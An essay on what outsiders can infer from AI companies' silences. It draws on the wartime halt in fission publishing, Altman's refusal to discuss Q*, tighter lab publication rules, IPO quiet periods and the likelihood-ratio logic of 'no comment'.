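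Suppose all five companies from the earlier example, with scores from 20 to 100, have finished testing. Publishing carries no direct penalty for the four lower-scoring companies, but the company with 100 would lose the equivalent of 85 points because rivals would copy its method, so it stays silent. Its silence raises the average score of the silent group, which makes silence more attractive to weak companies. As a result, the companies with 60 and 80 publish, while those with 20, 40 and 100 stay silent.

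| | Before the company decides | If it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it has a weak model (20 or 40) | 40% | 67% |
| Chance that it has the best model (100) | 20% | 33% |
| Expected score | 60 | 53 |

Silence makes both extreme scores more likely and rules out every score between them. An outsider who tracked only the expected score would miss most of this change, because that score falls by just seven points.

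In 2026, Anthropic showed METR material that it kept from the public. One gap in the published documents concealed valuable research and another concealed weak monitoring, but a reader could not have known this from the gaps alone.

Outsiders can sometimes narrow down why a company is silent by looking at what it refuses to discuss. A company protecting a method can often publish the result without the method, as OpenAI did when it announced o3's scores. If a company describes its method freely but won't give a score, the reason is more likely to be a poor score than secrecy about the method. This test is imperfect because competitors can learn from a result alone that an approach is worth pursuing, as nuclear physicists discovered in 1939.

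### The missing fission papers

Scientists learned at the start of 1939 that uranium atoms could split, a process called nuclear fission, and they published around a hundred papers on it that year. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how those papers stopped appearing. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb, tried in the spring to persuade colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to withhold their results. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, and in April it published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons, which could split other atoms. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility and prompted official research in Britain and Germany.

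When war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission and on anything else of possible military use. American physicists continued until June 1940, when two researchers at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, which alarmed colleagues as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks, he and his colleagues controlled which fission papers appeared in the United States, without any government involvement.

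In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without bombardment. In 1942, as a lieutenant in the Red Army, he looked through foreign journals for work on fission. He found nothing from the previous two years by anyone in Britain, the United States or Germany, according to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City. The physicists who used to write about fission had published nothing new at all, according to the website Scientific Russia. Flyorov wrote to Stalin that the Germans and the Western Allies must be working on an atomic bomb, and that the Soviet Union needed one too.

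He was right about the research, and he had good grounds for his inference. Physicists had published steadily before the silence, so he knew what was missing. Then many of them stopped abruptly and at the same time. If each of ten physicists had a 20% chance of publishing nothing for two years because of illness, teaching or a change of subject, the chance of all ten doing so independently would be about one in ten million.

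The physicists' silences were not fully independent, however, because the war gave them all an ordinary reason to publish less. The American papers are the most important part of the evidence because the United States did not enter the war until December 1941, about a year and a half after its physicists stopped publishing on fission.

The silence in the journals showed that many experts thought the subject was dangerous, but Flyorov could not tell from it how far anyone had got. Nobody had a bomb in 1942, and American physicists had begun withholding papers before their government had a large programme. Germany's silence looked the same as America's, but the German project was going badly. According to Weart, its scientists had wrongly ruled out carbon as a reactor material and never obtained enough heavy water, which they chose instead.

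Stalin also had better evidence than missing papers. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence reported British and American work on a fission weapon soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. According to an archivist's note to a letter by Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, scientists and intelligence reports both prompted Stalin to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943.

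Few of the AI industry's silences meet Flyorov's conditions:

| Silence | Steady flow before | Abrupt stop | Many people at once | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1940 to 1942 | yes | yes | yes | the war, but only in part |
| Altman on Q*, from November 2023 | no | no | no | companies rarely discuss leaks |
| AI laboratories' tighter publication rules | yes | no | yes | competition |
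| A quiet period before a share offering | usually | often | yes | securities law |

### Altman and Q*

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Reuters then reported that, before the dismissal, staff researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. It linked the letter to a project called Q*. Some people at OpenAI reportedly thought Q* might be a breakthrough towards AGI, although it could so far solve only school-level maths problems. A source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter.

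When The Verge asked Altman about Q* at the end of the month, he said he had "no particular comment on that unfortunate leak". In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that OpenAI was not ready to talk about it. Many people took his reluctance as a sign that the company had something extraordinary.

Altman's refusal to discuss Q* was almost useless as evidence. He had not been reporting regularly on OpenAI's internal projects, so his silence was not a change, and he would probably have declined whether Q* was a breakthrough, a modest improvement or a failure. His use of the word "leak" was more informative, because people don't usually call a made-up story a leak. He also told Fridman that OpenAI considered better reasoning an important direction but had not yet "cracked the code".

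Reuters later reported that Q* had become a project called Strawberry, and in September 2024 OpenAI released the resulting model as o1. Some people had thought Altman was hiding an important advance, and others had thought he was hiding AGI. The first group was right, since o1 was not AGI but did introduce the reasoning method behind much of OpenAI's later progress. Altman's refusal to answer had given neither group a reason to prefer its own theory.

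### Tighter publication policies

AI companies used to publish much more about their methods. In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the computing power used to train it and the training method, citing competition and safety.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had also tightened its publication rules, including a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Current and former staff said the laboratory was most reluctant to publish innovations that competitors could exploit and findings that made its Gemini models look bad. To an outsider, a missing DeepMind paper could therefore have meant either a valuable discovery or an embarrassing one.

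The laboratories became secretive over several years, and they had an obvious commercial reason once ChatGPT showed how much money was at stake. The general decline in publication is therefore poor evidence of any particular breakthrough. A rule against publishing on a whole subject hides routine work as well as discoveries, so a paper may be missing only because of the rule.

A gap in publications on one topic could still be informative if the publication rules had not changed. Suppose eight researchers at a laboratory have each published every year on how models can keep learning after release. All eight then stop writing about it for 18 months but continue to publish on other subjects. A six-month embargo would not explain so long a gap, and a general ban would have stopped their other papers too. If none of them had changed jobs, an outsider could reasonably conclude that the company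 had begun to treat the topic as important. The outsider would still not know whether the researchers had solved the problem, as was the case with German fission research.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave outsiders new baselines when they published their pretraining losses in late 2026. If either company updates its record regularly for a year or two and then stops, people will notice, but they should be careful about inferring why. Its loss might have stopped falling, or might have fallen so fast that the company no longer wanted competitors to see it.

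### The quiet period before a share offering

US securities law limits what a company may say while it prepares to sell shares to the public, to keep it from building demand outside its prospectus. This quiet period starts before the company files its registration statement and, in practice, usually lasts until 25 days after trading begins. Companies may continue some ordinary communications, such as factual information for customers, but interviews that promote the company's future can create legal problems. In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's offering, and Google added the text to its prospectus to address the legal problem.

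Silence during a quiet period is almost no evidence about a company's unreleased models, even though it can meet three of Flyorov's conditions when executives who had talked constantly all stop at once. The law fully explains the change. Lawyers would give the same advice whether the company's internal model was wonderful or disappointing, so the likelihood ratio of the silence is about 1.

Gow and colleagues found that companies planning to raise money answered slightly more questions on earnings calls overall, perhaps to reassure investors. But they became less willing to answer questions about future performance, where their answers could expose them to lawsuits. Those questions matter most to anyone trying to learn about unreleased models. The companies in the study were already publicly traded, so the pattern might differ for a company going public.

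Comparing how much Anthropic's and OpenAI's executives disclosed in autumn 2026 is unreliable because Anthropic held its public offering on 19 November. Altman had said in September that OpenAI would not go public that year, so its executives were freer to talk. If Anthropic's executives were more guarded in October, securities law would be enough to explain it.

Anthropic did not stay quiet for the usual 25 days after its shares began trading. Within 15 days, Alpöge had released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Amodei had published his second essay on pacing AI, and Kaplan had disclosed the scores of three internal models. Some of this may have been ready earlier and held back until the offering, so a burst of announcements after an offering does not necessarily mean that research has just sped up.

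### Why "we never comment" conveys nothing

A refusal to comment is informative when the speaker sometimes does comment. Suppose an executive denies 80% of false rumours and says "no comment" to the rest, and to every true rumour. "No comment" is five times as likely if a rumour is true as if it is false. A listener who thought there was a 10% chance that a rumoured secret breakthrough was real should raise that estimate to about 36% after hearing "no comment".

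If the executive says "no comment" to every rumour, true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener's estimate should stay at 10%. Governments use this method to protect secrets. In the 1970s the US Central Intelligence Agency refused to confirm or deny that it had records about the Glomar Explorer, a ship it had used to try to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. American officials still call such a reply a "Glomar response".

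A policy of not commenting on rumours works only if the speaker follows it even when a denial would be convenient. A company has to leave false and damaging rumours uncorrected, and it can't confirm flattering ones. AI executives have not shown this discipline. Altman declined to discuss Q* in 2023 but flatly denied the rumour in January 2025 that OpenAI had built AGI. That denial made his future refusals a little more informative, because listeners now know he is willing to reject at least some false stories.

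In March 2026, after drafts about its Mythos model leaked, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model. If a company usually confirms accurate leaks, a "no comment" makes a rumour less likely to be true. But one confirmation does not show that Anthropic usually confirms them, and it could hardly have denied that the model existed when its own drafts described it.
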